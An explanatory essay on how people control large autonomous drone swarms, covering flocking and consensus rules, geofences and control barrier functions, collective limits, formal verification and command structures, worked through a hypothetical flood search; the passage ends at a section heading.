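# Human control of large autonomous swarms

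## What a swarm is and what it means to control one

A robot swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another towards a common goal and that a person directs as a group, not one by one. The vehicles are mostly small drones or wheeled ground robots, each with its own motors, sensors, computer and radio. The word comes from biology, where flocks of starlings and schools of fish move together without a leader. Engineers adopted the idea because such a group can grow easily and can lose members without failing. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) lists reconnaissance, environmental monitoring, search and space exploration among the possible uses, but adds that most robot swarms had not yet left the laboratory or the simulator. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) cites a system with which one person supervised 174 ground and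 air vehicles.

The person in charge of a swarm is responsible for the result but does not steer any of the vehicles. In a hypothetical case, a river has flooded a district of 12 square kilometres and stranded people on roofs and upper floors. Nobody knows where they are, and one operator (the person who directs and supervises the swarm while it works) has 60 camera drones to find them. If the area is divided evenly, each drone covers 0.2 square kilometres, a square about 450 metres on a side.

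### Swarms, fleets and choreographed formations

In a fleet, 60 pilots could search the district by each flying one drone and telling the others by radio where they had looked, so all the coordination happens among the people. In a choreographed formation, a planner could compute 60 flight paths the night before and load one into each drone. The drones exchange no information, so if one drops into the water, its square stays unsearched until a person notices. In a swarm, the lost drone's neighbours stop receiving its signal and extend their own search into the gap.

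In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper on military swarms for European policymakers, Verbruggen (2019) distinguishes swarms from other groups of machines by their internal communication and coordination. She calls many machines that attack at the same moment without coordinating "proto-swarms".

By that test, much of what people sell or report as swarms does not qualify. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, gives several examples. The drones in the show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang flew programmed patterns and did not interact. The drones in an Indian military demonstration did not interact either. A "swarm" attack on a Syrian convoy turned out to involve several remotely controlled aircraft. She conceded that the line can blur, since one application can now send commands to many drones at once even though the drones exchange nothing with each other. Her conclusion that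 no true swarm had reached the battlefield dates from early 2021, but people still use the word loosely. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, complain that "swarm" has become a buzzword for almost any multi-agent system. They also report that engineers tend to call a drone light show a swarm and biologists tend to say it isn't one, though they give no survey figures.

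Roboticists often define a swarm more narrowly. Kolling and colleagues classify robots as a multi-robot system, not a swarm, if they search different areas for disaster victims without coordinating, or if they work from explicit group plans and assigned roles. In a swarm, they write, nobody states the global behaviour explicitly, and a single robot probably could not do anything useful alone. Vega and Nowzari go further and require similar members and no designated leader or external control, a condition they admit is "semantically complicated". Under a strict reading of that condition, the flood search would no longer count as a swarm once the operator gave an order.

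Barca describes the same split between the many researchers who say that swarms have no central control or global knowledge and others who want to keep an operator, which probably requires some of both. Verbruggen counts centrally led groups as swarms because the policy debate does. This wider usage is more practical for a study of human control, since a definition that excluded any group a person can command would leave little to study. Under it, a swarm may or may not have a leader, and how its members divide decisions among themselves is part of its command structure.

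### How local rules produce group behaviour

The best-known example comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted a flock of birds on the screen without scripting the path of every bird, which he thought tedious, error-prone and hard to edit afterwards. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules and let the boids interact. Current usage, as in the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Boids*, a teaching page, names them as follows:

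- Separation: if a neighbour is too close, steer away from it.
- Alignment: adjust your velocity towards the average velocity of your neighbours.
- Cohesion: move towards the average position of your neighbours.

All three rules refer only to a boid's neighbours. Cohesion hardly pulls on a boid deep inside the flock, because it has neighbours on every side and their average position is close to its own. The pull is strong at the edge, where all the neighbours are on one side. The flock therefore holds together although no rule specifies its outline, and it can still split around an obstacle and carry on as two flocks. In an earlier version, Reynolds had every boid steer for the centre of the whole flock, and widely scattered boids all converged on that point at once.

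The rules can also conflict. Each one produces a request to accelerate in some direction, and at first Reynolds simply averaged the requests. This worked tolerably, but when a boid was flying at a wall and one request pointed left and another right, the two largely cancelled and the boid kept flying toward the wall. He then limited each boid's total acceleration and had the program fulfil the requests in order of priority until it reached the limit, starting with separation, then alignment, then cohesion. Local rules still don't let the designer control the result directly, and Reynolds reported spending a lot of time trying to get flocks to move as he intended.

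The consensus rule is simpler and allows exact statements. Each vehicle holds a number, such as its search height, and repeatedly moves that number towards those of its neighbours:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + e \sum_{j} \left(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\right)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the value of vehicle $i$ at step $t$, the sum runs over its neighbours $j$, and $e$ is the step size, which sets how far a vehicle moves at each exchange. Suppose three of the flood drones, A, B and C, fly in a line, starting at heights of 30, 60 and 120 metres. A and C are out of radio range of each other, but both exchange messages with B. If $e$ is 0.25, then at the first step B adds its differences from A (30 metres lower) and C (60 metres higher) to get 30, and climbs a quarter of that, 7.5 metres.

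| Step | A (m) | B (m) | C (m) | Gap between A and C (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 90 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 105 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 69.4 | 95.6 | 50.6 |
| 3 | 51.1 | 69.8 | 89.1 | 38.0 |
| 4 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 84.3 | 28.5 |

The heights approach 70 metres, the average of the three starting values, because along each link one drone gains as much height as the other loses, so the total stays at 210 metres. The gap between A and C shrinks by a quarter at every step and falls below one metre at step 16.

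Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that such a network reaches the average from any starting values if every vehicle is connected to every other, directly or through others, the links work equally in both directions, and $e$ is smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any vehicle has. B has two neighbours, so any $e$ below 0.5 is safe. *The fastest linearly converging discrete-time average consensus using buffered information* (2022) gives a less cautious, exact limit of $2/\lambda_N$ for two-way links, where $\lambda_N$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix that records which vehicles are linked. For three drones in a line, $\lambda_N$ is 3, so the limit is two thirds.

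Above the limit, the group breaks down even though every drone follows its rule. With $e$ at 0.7, B goes from 60 metres to 81, then to 57.9, then to 83.3, and its swings keep growing. An engineer inspecting any one drone would find no fault, because the limit depends on the pattern of links across the group.

A single vehicle can also determine where the whole swarm settles. If a fault holds C at 120 metres, A and B climb to 120 as well instead of settling at 70. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that when one agent leaves its value unchanged, the others end up agreeing with it, and that two such agents with different values make agreement impossible. If A stays at 30 while C stays at 120, B comes to rest between them at 75. Fixing one vehicle's value on purpose and letting the rest follow is one of several ways an operator can steer a swarm.

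### Emergence

Emergence is group behaviour that results from interactions among members and that nobody programmed into any individual member. For example, nothing in a boid's program describes a flock, and none of the three drones starts with the number 70.

Many writers add surprise to this definition, so that behaviour counts as emergent only if the observer could not have predicted it. Vega and Nowzari make the observer central. In their example, six objects move evenly around a circle, and there are four possible explanations. The objects may be parts of one rigid turning body, like the figures on a merry-go-round. They may be separate things carried along by the same outside force. They may be robots with a one-bit sensor that turn hard one way when they detect another robot and hard the other way when they don't. Or they may run a controller that an engineer designed to make circles.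 The motion is the same in all four cases, but the first involves no emergence, the second only the trivial "nominal" kind that a clock also has, and the last two "weak" emergence, in which each member's movement depends on the others. Only the robots with the one-bit sensor pass Vega and Nowzari's test for a swarm. They conclude that observing the motion is not enough to settle the question, and that emergence depends on what the observer knows as well as what the observer sees.

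Some of the writers they cite disagree, and hold that whether a phenomenon is emergent does not depend on what anyone knows about it. This view has some merit, because whether a robot's movement depends on its neighbours is a fact about the robot. Two observers who classify the circle differently do so because at least one of them has not seen the program, so "subjective" may be too strong a word. An operator still cannot tell from a tidy picture on the screen what is producing it. The difference appears when something disturbs the group. Removing one of the objects that an outside force carries leaves the other five circling as before, with a gap, but removing one of the reactive robots may cause the rest to close up or the circle to fall apart.

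Trying to remove emergence from a swarm would be a mistake. Vega and Nowzari argue that a group without any weak emergence is probably inflexible. The flood search needs flexibility because nobody can plan beforehand for a drone that fails or a street full of cables. But engineers also want the group to be predictable, which conflicts with making it flexible.

### Supervisory control and the four abilities

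One person cannot directly pilot 60 drones. Someone who gave each drone a second of attention in turn would take a minute to return to the first. At 10 metres a second, it would have flown about 600 metres by then, more than the width of its square. That leaves supervisory control, in which the person sets goals and limits and steps in when needed, while the machines do the moment-to-moment work. The idea is much older than swarms. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) traces it through decades of industrial process control and gives the home thermostat as a simple example. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

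According to Verbruggen, supervisory control demands less intensive attention, so one person can handle more machines with less fatigue, but it also brings boredom and lapses of attention. Taking over in an emergency is the weak point, because the operator first has to work out what state the system is in.

Even a swarm that ran itself perfectly would need a human operator. Kolling and colleagues explain that an operator can notice where the automation falls short, supply information the robots can't get, and pass on a change of purpose. In the flood, the operator might get a call from a woman whose parents are in an attic, or learn that rescue boats can reach only the northern half of the district before dark.

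To control a swarm, an operator needs four abilities: to set limits beforehand, to steer, to know what is happening, and to stop the swarm. A system can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, a choreographed formation gives its planner nearly complete control before take-off but very little afterwards, whereas a fleet that needs 60 pilots can change course at any moment. Even all four abilities together may not amount to "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that people must understand and influence a machine enough to be responsible for what it does.

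Setting limits comes first because it does not depend on the radio link. Before take-off, the operator draws a geofence, a programmed boundary that a vehicle must not cross, around the 12 square kilometres. The operator also sets a minimum height above the roofs and the battery charge at which a drone must turn back. Each drone can check these limits itself. But some limits apply to the whole group, and the runaway step size shows why checks on single vehicles will not detect every problem.

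Steering means changing the swarm's objective while it flies, for instance by moving more of the search to the streets around a hospital. The operator usually adjusts a goal or parameter, or directs a few vehicles, and the effect takes time to reach the others through their interactions. If the three drones in the example exchanged messages once a second, they would need 16 seconds to come within a metre of a common height, and 60 drones in a long chain would need far longer.

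Sixty moving dots on a map show where the drones are, but the operator also needs to know which streets they have searched and whether a blank area is empty of people or just unvisited. Delay makes this harder because the operator sees an earlier state of the swarm. Barca singles out slow communication between operator and swarm as a major obstacle.

When the swarm is told to stop, each drone needs somewhere to go, because one that cuts its motors over the flood falls into the water or onto the people it was looking for. The order also has to reach all 60 drones. Verbruggen notes that decentralised swarms, those without a leader or central planner, appeal to armed forces partly because they depend less on constant communication with the operator. But a swarm that can keep searching when it loses its link will also keep searching if it misses the order to stop.

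## Limits on what each vehicle and the whole group may do

An operator can limit what each vehicle does, what the group does, or both. Individual agency is what a single vehicle may decide and do without the operator's approval, such as flying around a cable that hangs across its street. Collective agency is what the group as a whole may decide and do without that approval, such as moving half of the flood search to the north of the district. Limiting detours around cables does not restrict that move.

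### One agent or many

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, examines whether a swarm is many agents with local goals or one agent with a global goal (the result the operator wants from the whole swarm). It defines an agent as something that can act independently, react to its environment and pursue a goal. Some researchers want people to guide selected leaders within a swarm, which suggests that the members act as individuals. Others treat the swarm as a single agent.

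The article's example is a drone swarm that maps a large area, with each drone photographing one segment. If a drone fails, its segment is missing from the map. The article counts this swarm as many agents because each drone has its own goal. In a self-healing variant, the remaining drones divide the missing segment among themselves and cover it in addition to their own. The article counts this swarm as one agent because the drones change their behaviour for the sake of the common result. The two swarms may differ only in what happens after a drone fails.

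The Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms* applies the same reasoning to a 2023 demonstration in which the Australian Army flew one swarm for surveillance and another to jam radio signals. It discusses how the surveillance swarm might have divided its area but does not report how the swarm did so.

The operator's limits help determine whether a swarm can cover for a lost drone. If one flood drone falls into the water, four neighbours can divide its square among themselves, each searching a quarter more area, but only if they are allowed to enter it. If the operator has confined every drone to its own square, the gap stays open even if the software could have reassigned the area. Opening all 12 square kilometres to every drone lets the swarm fill such gaps, but any drone may then turn up anywhere in the district.

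The article concludes that the answer depends on context, which seems right, though the context can change during a flight. The flood drones, for example, work as 60 separate searchers until the first one drops out. The article's claim that the members of a self-healing swarm could not successfully operate alone is harder to accept, because in its own mapping example any drone could map a segment without the others.

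The article then gives four rules for defining goals. "Find the people", as an instruction to the flood swarm, breaks all of them.

- Be specific, so that nobody can read the goal in two ways: "photograph every roof and every upper-floor window in the district".
- State whether the goal is local or global. Here it is global, and a drone that has finished its own square has not finished the job.
- Set a time: "before 18:00". In the article's example, one agent returns its data after 10 minutes and another after 30, and the difference can make the information useless in a fast-changing situation.
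- Make the goal measurable, so that the answer to "is it done?" is yes or no.

Under the yes-or-no rule, a swarm that has searched 59 of 60 squares by 18:00 has failed its global goal, although its pictures may have saved dozens of people. An operator would therefore also want to know the share completed. Checking either the result or the share in flight is a separate problem.

These rules belong to a framework with five parts. Under "agency", planners decide whether the swarm is one agent or many. Under "goals", they define local or global goals to match and choose how to monitor them. Under "information", they identify which information is critical to safety and how to assure it. Under "communication", they decide which members must exchange messages and who manages the exchange. Under "interdependencies", they map the points where one member's failure would stop others, and then monitor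 those points. The article applies this conceptual framework on paper to an Australian Army project that combines swarms with mixed human-machine teams, and reports no experiment. The framework gives planners a sensible list of questions but no method for making machines follow the resulting decisions.

### Bounds on a single vehicle

A bound is a limit on behaviour that people set in advance and the machines enforce. The flood drones already have a permitted area, a minimum height and a battery charge at which they must turn back. The operator might add these:

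- Speed: fly no faster than 10 metres a second.
- Actions: take photographs, but do not land on a roof or drop anything.
- Fixed goals: change the order of the streets if necessary, but never the deadline or the list of streets.

The limit on goals matters because members of a swarm keep adjusting one another's values. In the earlier consensus example, a fault held drone C at 120 metres and drew A and B up to the same height. If every drone's program caps its height at 100 metres, A and B stop at 100, even though C is still broken.

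It also matters who sets the limits. Verbruggen compares two air-defence systems. With Aegis, a naval system, commanders write a doctrine for each new mission, limiting how the system may work in specific situations. Operators of the Patriot surface-to-air system choose from modes that its designers programmed, so they have less room to fit the limits to the mission.

### Geofences and control barrier functions

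The simplest way to enforce a permitted area is a geofence. The drone's computer compares its satellite position with a stored outline and triggers a response, such as stopping or flying home, when the drone crosses the line. This check does not detect an outline that is in the wrong place, a mistake that played a part in a drone-show accident. Even with a correct outline, a drone that starts braking at the line will overshoot it. A drone flying at 10 metres a second that can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop.

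A control barrier function deals with this by limiting the speed of approach long before the boundary. If $h$ is the distance to the boundary, the drone must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the drone approaches. The constant $a$ sets how late the drone may slow down. If $a$ is 0.5 per second, the drone may approach the boundary at up to 10 metres a second when it is 20 metres away, but at only 1 metre a second when it is 2 metres away. At the boundary, the permitted approach speed is zero. The rule does not restrict flight along the boundary or away from it.

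A drone that always approaches the boundary as fast as the rule allows slows down as it gets closer, and its remaining distance is $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-at}$. From 20 metres, it is 7.4 metres away after two seconds and 2.7 metres after four, and it never reaches the boundary. The rule is usually applied as a filter, which takes the velocity proposed by the search software and replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies the inequality. An engineer then does not need to prove anything about the search software to show that the drone will not cross the boundary.

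The guarantee holds only if the drone can brake hard enough. On the fastest permitted approach, it has to slow down at a rate of $a$ times its speed, which is 5 metres per second squared at 10 metres a second. The drone described above can manage half of that. With $a$ at 0.25 it can keep to the rule, but it has to start slowing 40 metres from the fence. The drone's position is also uncertain. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) allowed for 1.5 metres of satellite-positioning error in their outdoor flights. With that much error, a drone whose computer reports 2 metres to the fence may be half a metre from it, so the programmed fence should lie at least 1.5 metres inside the real one.

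### When every vehicle yields

The same inequality can keep vehicles apart if $h$ stands for the distance between two of them minus a minimum separation. A known drawback is deadlock. Suppose the minimum separation is 5 metres and two flood drones meet head-on in a street too narrow for them to pass. The search software in each drone commands it to fly forward, the filter cuts its speed, and the two end up hovering 5 metres apart until their batteries run low.

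*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the pull of each robot's goal cancels the push of the safety rule. The balance lies on the boundary of the safe set, where any further movement towards the goal would break the rule. Deadlock thus occurs when the rule works but the robots have no other instructions for getting past each other. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) describes how deadlocked robots stay safe but cannot complete their tasks. It also reports a worse problem in crowds, where several safety constraints may conflict and leave the controller with no permitted action.

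The 2022 analysis includes a decentralised procedure for resolving deadlocks, with a proof that it brings the robots safely to their goals. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator of when to start such a procedure. But Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) found in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* that the complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots, which is discouraging for a swarm of 60.

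### Why bounded members can make an unbounded group

Keeping every drone within its bounds does not guarantee that the group stays within bounds. To conclude that it does, one must assume that the swarm consists only of its drones and that whatever is true of each drone is true of all of them together.

Engineers can often verify that each drone keeps to its bounds. Verbruggen writes that they can check whether individual members meet their specifications, although much swarm software is ad hoc and formal proof is uncommon. The verification holds only for working drones, because a drone with a dead motor falls wherever it is.

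A swarm consists only of its drones, but its behavior also depends on how they are linked and the order in which they act. In the consensus example, when the step size was too large, the drones' heights diverged even though every drone followed its rule.

A swarm can break a group limit even when every drone obeys its own. This cannot happen with a geofence, because if all 60 drones are inside the district, so is the swarm. Collisions involve two drones, so they have to be checked by pair. Sixty drones form 1,770 pairs, and if every pair keeps its distance, no drones collide with each other. Individual limits do not guarantee a group limit on anything that adds up across the swarm, such as noise, radio traffic or time spent over one place.

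Suppose the flooded district has a hospital with a helipad, and helicopters cannot land while a drone is within a zone 100 metres across. The operator allows each drone 2 minutes in the zone. If all 60 drones use their time at once, helicopters cannot land for 2 minutes, but if the drones come one after another, helicopters cannot land for 120 minutes, even though every drone has kept to its limit.

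If the route back to the charging point passes a hospital and the vehicles' batteries run low one after another, the vehicles form a queue past the hospital without anyone having programmed it. This is an example of emergence.

### Three ways to enforce a collective bound

The operator therefore needs to limit the drones' combined time in the zone to 4 minutes (240 seconds) in any one hour. If two drones are inside at once, both count, so the total may overstate the time that helicopters lose but never understates it. Each second should become available again only an hour after a drone has used it. If the whole allowance were instead renewed on the hour, the swarm could use 4 minutes just before three o'clock and 4 more just after, keeping helicopters away for 8 minutes in a row.

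One solution is a central counter. A computer on the ground keeps the balance, and a drone must request time and receive a grant before it enters. Little time is wasted, because a drone that reserves 12 seconds and uses 10 can return the other 2. However, the drone needs a working link at the moment of entry. In the flights by Phillips and colleagues, each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. If losses are independent, a request and its reply both get through 36 per cent of the time at that rate, and a drone needs 11 attempts for a 99 per cent chance of an answer. At one attempt a second, it may have to wait 11 seconds outside the zone. If the counter fails, every drone has to stay out to keep the group within the bound.

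*Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (Loures, Raffo and Pena, 2026) proposes a central layer of this general type for delivery drones in a city. The layer tracks which points and corridors are occupied and broadcasts a list of prohibited moves. Each drone then picks the best route among the moves that remain. The layer can also close a point to all drones at once, which works as a geofence that can change during the flight. It limits which drones can be where at a given moment, but limiting total time would require adding a counter.

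Tokens remove the need for the central computer. The operator divides the 240 seconds into 24 tokens of 10 seconds, each long enough for one crossing of the zone at 10 metres a second. A drone may enter only if it holds a token, and a drone without one requests one from its neighbours. If the sender keeps its token until the receiver confirms the transfer, a late or missing confirmation may let both drones use the same 10 seconds, which breaks the bound. The sender should therefore cancel its right to use the token before transmitting it. A lost message then permanently destroys the token, which wastes its 10 seconds but keeps the bound intact.

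With 40 per cent of messages lost, a single round of transfers would destroy about 10 of the 24 tokens. If the sender sends the same numbered message five times, all five fail in only about one in a hundred transfers, because $0.4^5$ is about 0.01. Tokens are still lost when the drone holding them falls into the water.

If the swarm's limit of 240 seconds an hour in the zone is split equally among its 60 drones, each drone gets 4 seconds. Each can enforce its share with its own clock, without exchanging messages, so the limit holds even if the radio fails. But a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers only 40 metres in that time and cannot cross the 100-metre zone, which makes the allowance almost useless.

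| Method | Messages needed | If the radio fails | What it wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | A request and a reply for each entry | No drone may enter | Time that a drone reserves and does not hand back |
| Tokens | Transfers between neighbours | Only drones that already hold tokens may enter | Lost tokens, and tokens held by drones that don't need them |
| Fixed share | None | Nothing changes | Every share too short for a crossing |

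The operator can make fixed shares workable by dividing the time less evenly. If ten drones search around the hospital and the other 50 must avoid the zone, each of the ten gets 24 seconds an hour, enough for two crossings. I would choose this for a flood with bad radio if I were not worried about losing drones, but none of the other 50 may take over if the ten fail.

 

If a drone comes down on the helipad with a dead motor, somebody has to walk out and pick it up, whichever accounting method is used.

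### What formal methods can prove

Formal methods prove a statement about every run of a mathematical model of a system, whereas tests cover only some runs of the system itself. Engineers often write such statements in temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Examples are "the total time in the zone over the past hour is always at most 240 seconds" and "a drone eventually searches every street". A model checker then checks every possible run of the model for one that breaks the statement.

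Checking every possible execution is difficult because there are so many. Even if the model records only whether each of the 60 drones is inside or outside the helipad zone, there are $2^{60}$ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 36 years. Verbruggen cites this "state space explosion" as one reason errors in emergent swarms are so hard to find and reproduce.

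Symmetry can make the model smaller. If the drones are identical and the bound does not depend on which drones are inside, the model only needs the number inside, which has 61 possible values. In a related approach, Loures and colleagues construct the control logic once for a representative drone and copy it for the others with new labels, so the size of the central layer's logic depends on the map and not on the number of drones. Their guarantee requires the list of prohibited moves to be the same for all drones at all times, which a network that loses 40 per cent of its messages would not ensure without further measures.

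The method comes from supervisory control theory, in which the "supervisor" is software, not a person. The designer models what a machine can do and what it should do as sequences of events. Some events are commands that the software can withhold, such as "enter the zone". Others, such as "battery low", are outside its control. An algorithm then constructs a supervisor that withholds any command that could lead to a violation. Since the supervisor cannot prevent "battery low", it has to withhold "enter the zone" from a drone whose battery might not last the crossing.

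According to *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025), such a supervisor guarantees that the system meets all the modelled requirements, that the supervisor withholds only commands it can withhold, and that the system can always reach a state the designer has marked, such as a finished task. The last guarantee means only that a route to such a state exists in the model, not that the machine will take it. The two drones in the narrow street might satisfy it if their model contains an event "way clear" that never occurs.

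The largest physical test here is ten years old. Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control theory applied to swarm robotics*, automatically generated control code for small ground robots from such models. In ten trials, 600 robots in an arena 2.2 metres square sorted themselves into groups around leaders. In another ten, 40 larger robots had to gather in one place. One to three robots stopped responding in half of these trials, but the rest gathered every time. The proofs cover the controller in each robot. The researchers checked by eye that the groups formed as intended, and they acknowledge that 600 robots are difficult to monitor.

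Proofs about the group usually start from a model of the whole swarm. Lopes and colleagues describe a method in which designers check this model against the requirements and then use it to guide how they program the robots. A person still has to make the robots match the model. According to Verbruggen, group-level models often fail in practice because the robots do not act in step, their programs contain deliberate randomness, and no robot has information about the whole swarm. She does not consider the problem unsolvable in principle.

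Recent work is still mostly small in scale or theoretical. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) uses Z, a notation built on sets and logical statements, to specify how robots arrange themselves into shapes. In *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems*, Burns, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) use a supervisor to bring lost drones back into a controlled region after a fault or an attack. They demonstrate this with ten simulated drones and call the practical use of such methods in swarm robotics "largely underexplored".

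Phillips and colleagues tested their system outdoors, which is rare. In their survey of 330 recent papers on swarm control, verification and task management, 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment and 1 per cent flew more than three drones. Their system checks for possible collisions during flight. Every half second, each of eight drones computes and broadcasts a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers.

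To test this, the researchers ordered all the drones to the same point at the same height. The system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and the drones hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear. That is strong evidence for eight drones, but a system with a failure rate of about 2 per cent could still pass 140 independent trials. These trials were not independent, because the drones shared a flight and a radio network. The slowest message in the second round of flights took 2.8 seconds, which would leave only 1.2 seconds of a four-second warning.

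The researchers calculate that the onboard computers could handle 3,968 drones. The same formula gives about 630 with the slower processing times from their second round. They expect the radio network to fail with far fewer drones than either figure. The method also proves nothing about the helipad, because it compares drones in pairs and does not add up their time.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), whose test vehicles include an indoor drone, warns that a robot may fail to finish its physical task or to end up where the designer intended, even if its supervisor has been proved to meet its specification. One reason is that specifications often require something of the robot only if its surroundings behave in a certain way. For example, a drone required to photograph the helipad whenever the helipad is clear could satisfy the specification by hovering over the helipad forever, because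 the helipad would then never be clear. The paper proposes checking the specification for such loopholes before generating the supervisor, and auditing the resulting strategy before a robot runs it.

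## Who decides inside the swarm

A swarm's command structure determines which vehicle or ground computer chooses among the actions that the swarm's bounds permit. Verbruggen distinguishes four structures. In a centralised swarm, a planner coordinates the tasks, either as one leader that commands every vehicle (centralised control) or through several layers of leaders (hierarchical coordination). In a decentralised swarm, the vehicles either decide together, for instance by voting or in an auction (coordination by consensus), or respond to the vehicles around them (emergent coordination).

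### One order, four routes

Suppose the 60 squares of the flooded district form a six-by-ten grid, with 30 on each bank of the river. The operator hears that the water is rising faster in the east and orders the swarm to search the eastern bank first. A few minutes later, one drone photographs four people on a school roof.

With a central controller, the order goes to a computer on the ground, which works out a new route for every drone and sends 60 separate messages. The picture of the school comes back to the same computer. The operator can inspect the whole plan before it goes out, and anyone can check afterwards which plan each drone was following and where it was sent. The radio is the bottleneck. If the channel carries 20 short messages a second, sending the routes takes three seconds, and a position report from every drone once a second would need three times the channel's capacity.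 Verbruggen similarly writes that centralised swarms find good-enough solutions quickly but are slow to distribute commands.

In a hierarchy, the operator sends the order to a few top-layer leaders. Each divides its share of the eastern squares among its subordinates, which do the same for theirs. The report from the school goes back up through the same leaders. They can merge it with other reports, so the operator receives a few summaries instead of 60 streams, but this loses detail. If a leader condenses five pictures into "people found in square 23", the operator can't tell how many people there are or which roof they are on. Each layer also adds delay.

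In a consensus swarm, the order reaches whichever drones are in radio range, and they pass it on. If a drone can reach only the squares next to its own, the order may need 14 links to cross the district from corner to corner. The drones then bid for the eastern squares until they agree which drone flies where. While they bid, the operator knows the goal but not the assignment. Verbruggen adds that people cannot easily see the local interactions while a consensus is forming, which makes progress hard to judge. The picture of the school passes from drone to drone until it reaches one near the operator.

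In an emergent swarm, the operator doesn't assign any drone to the eastern bank, but might raise a number in every drone's program that makes unsearched eastern streets more attractive. The drones then drift across the river while their separation rule keeps them from bunching up. How many end up in the east depends on their interactions, and the operator finds out by watching. This kind of coordination doesn't send back the picture of the school, so the designer has to add a relay, or the operator has to wait until the drone carrying the picture comes into range.

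| Structure | Speed | Predictability | Bandwidth | Loss of a member | Tracing responsibility for a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | Quick to plan, slow to send | High | High, and all at one point | Without the controller, no drone gets new orders | Easy: one plan on record |
| Hierarchy | A delay at every layer | High while the leaders work | Moderate, shared among leaders | A lost leader cuts off everything below it | Possible, through a chain of leaders |
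| Consensus | Slow if links are poor | The goal is predictable, the assignment less so | Repeated messages between neighbours | The others take over its tasks | Hard: the decision is spread over all bidders |
| Emergent | Instant local reactions, slow overall shift | Low | Low | Usually little effect | Very hard: there may be no decision to trace |

What follows legally or morally from such a record is a separate question.

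The two decentralised structures can differ in how well they recover from losses. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) removes up to three quarters of the drones from a simulated formation without notifying the survivors. Every drone broadcasts a claim to its position. When a drone fails, its claim fades, and a survivor in a less important position takes its place. After losing half its drones, the swarm restored 90 per cent of the high-priority part of the formation in 96 per cent of runs, taking a median of 186 time steps, compared with 128 for an auction method. After a loss of three quarters, the auction method recovered in 88 per cent of runs and the fading claims in 71 per cent. Reacting to neighbours is therefore the simplest choice but not necessarily the most robust.

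### The arithmetic of a hierarchy

If the operator and every leader each direct four vehicles, the top layer has 4 vehicles, the middle layer has 16, and the bottom layer has 64. Three layers therefore hold up to 84 vehicles, 24 more than the flood swarm needs. A report crosses at most three links, from a bottom vehicle to its middle-layer leader, then to a top-layer leader, then to the operator.

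Losing one top-layer leader cuts off up to 20 other vehicles, 4 in the middle layer and 16 at the bottom. Losing a middle-layer leader cuts off 4, and losing a bottom vehicle cuts off none. If all 84 vehicles are equally likely to fail, a failure cuts off 1.7 others on average, but this figure understates the effect of losing a top-layer leader.

A fourth layer raises the capacity to 340 vehicles and adds only one link to each report's path, but a failure at the top then cuts off 84 others. With four leaders at the top, the swarm loses about a quarter of its vehicles each time one of them fails, however many layers there are. A flatter hierarchy reduces the damage but requires each leader to keep up with more subordinates. With eight subordinates per leader, two layers hold 72 vehicles, a report crosses two links, and losing a top-layer leader cuts off 8 others.

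Unreliable radio harms a deep hierarchy more than a shallow one. At the 60 per cent delivery rate that Phillips and colleagues measured, a report has only a 22 per cent chance of crossing three links without a repeat. If each vehicle repeats the message once a second until the next one has it, the report takes five seconds on average to arrive, compared with 1.7 seconds over a single link. However, a drone in the far corner of the district may be unable to reach the operator over a single link.

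### When a drone loses sight of its predecessor

A fixed order of precedence is a hierarchy in which each leader has one subordinate. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprinted *Economist* article from 2026, reports that the Russian V2U attack drone works this way. Wings of different colours mark each drone's place in the order, which determines its target. If a drone sees its predecessor miss, it takes over the predecessor's job. But a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may move ahead out of turn and take its followers with it.

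The article gives no source for this weakness and does not report how often it occurs. The mechanism is plausible, though, and would affect a peaceful swarm too. A drone's camera shows the same empty sky whether the drone ahead has crashed or passed behind a building. If the second of 60 drones guesses wrong, the error can spread to the 58 behind it even though each of them follows its rule correctly.

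### Hierarchies that robots form and repair

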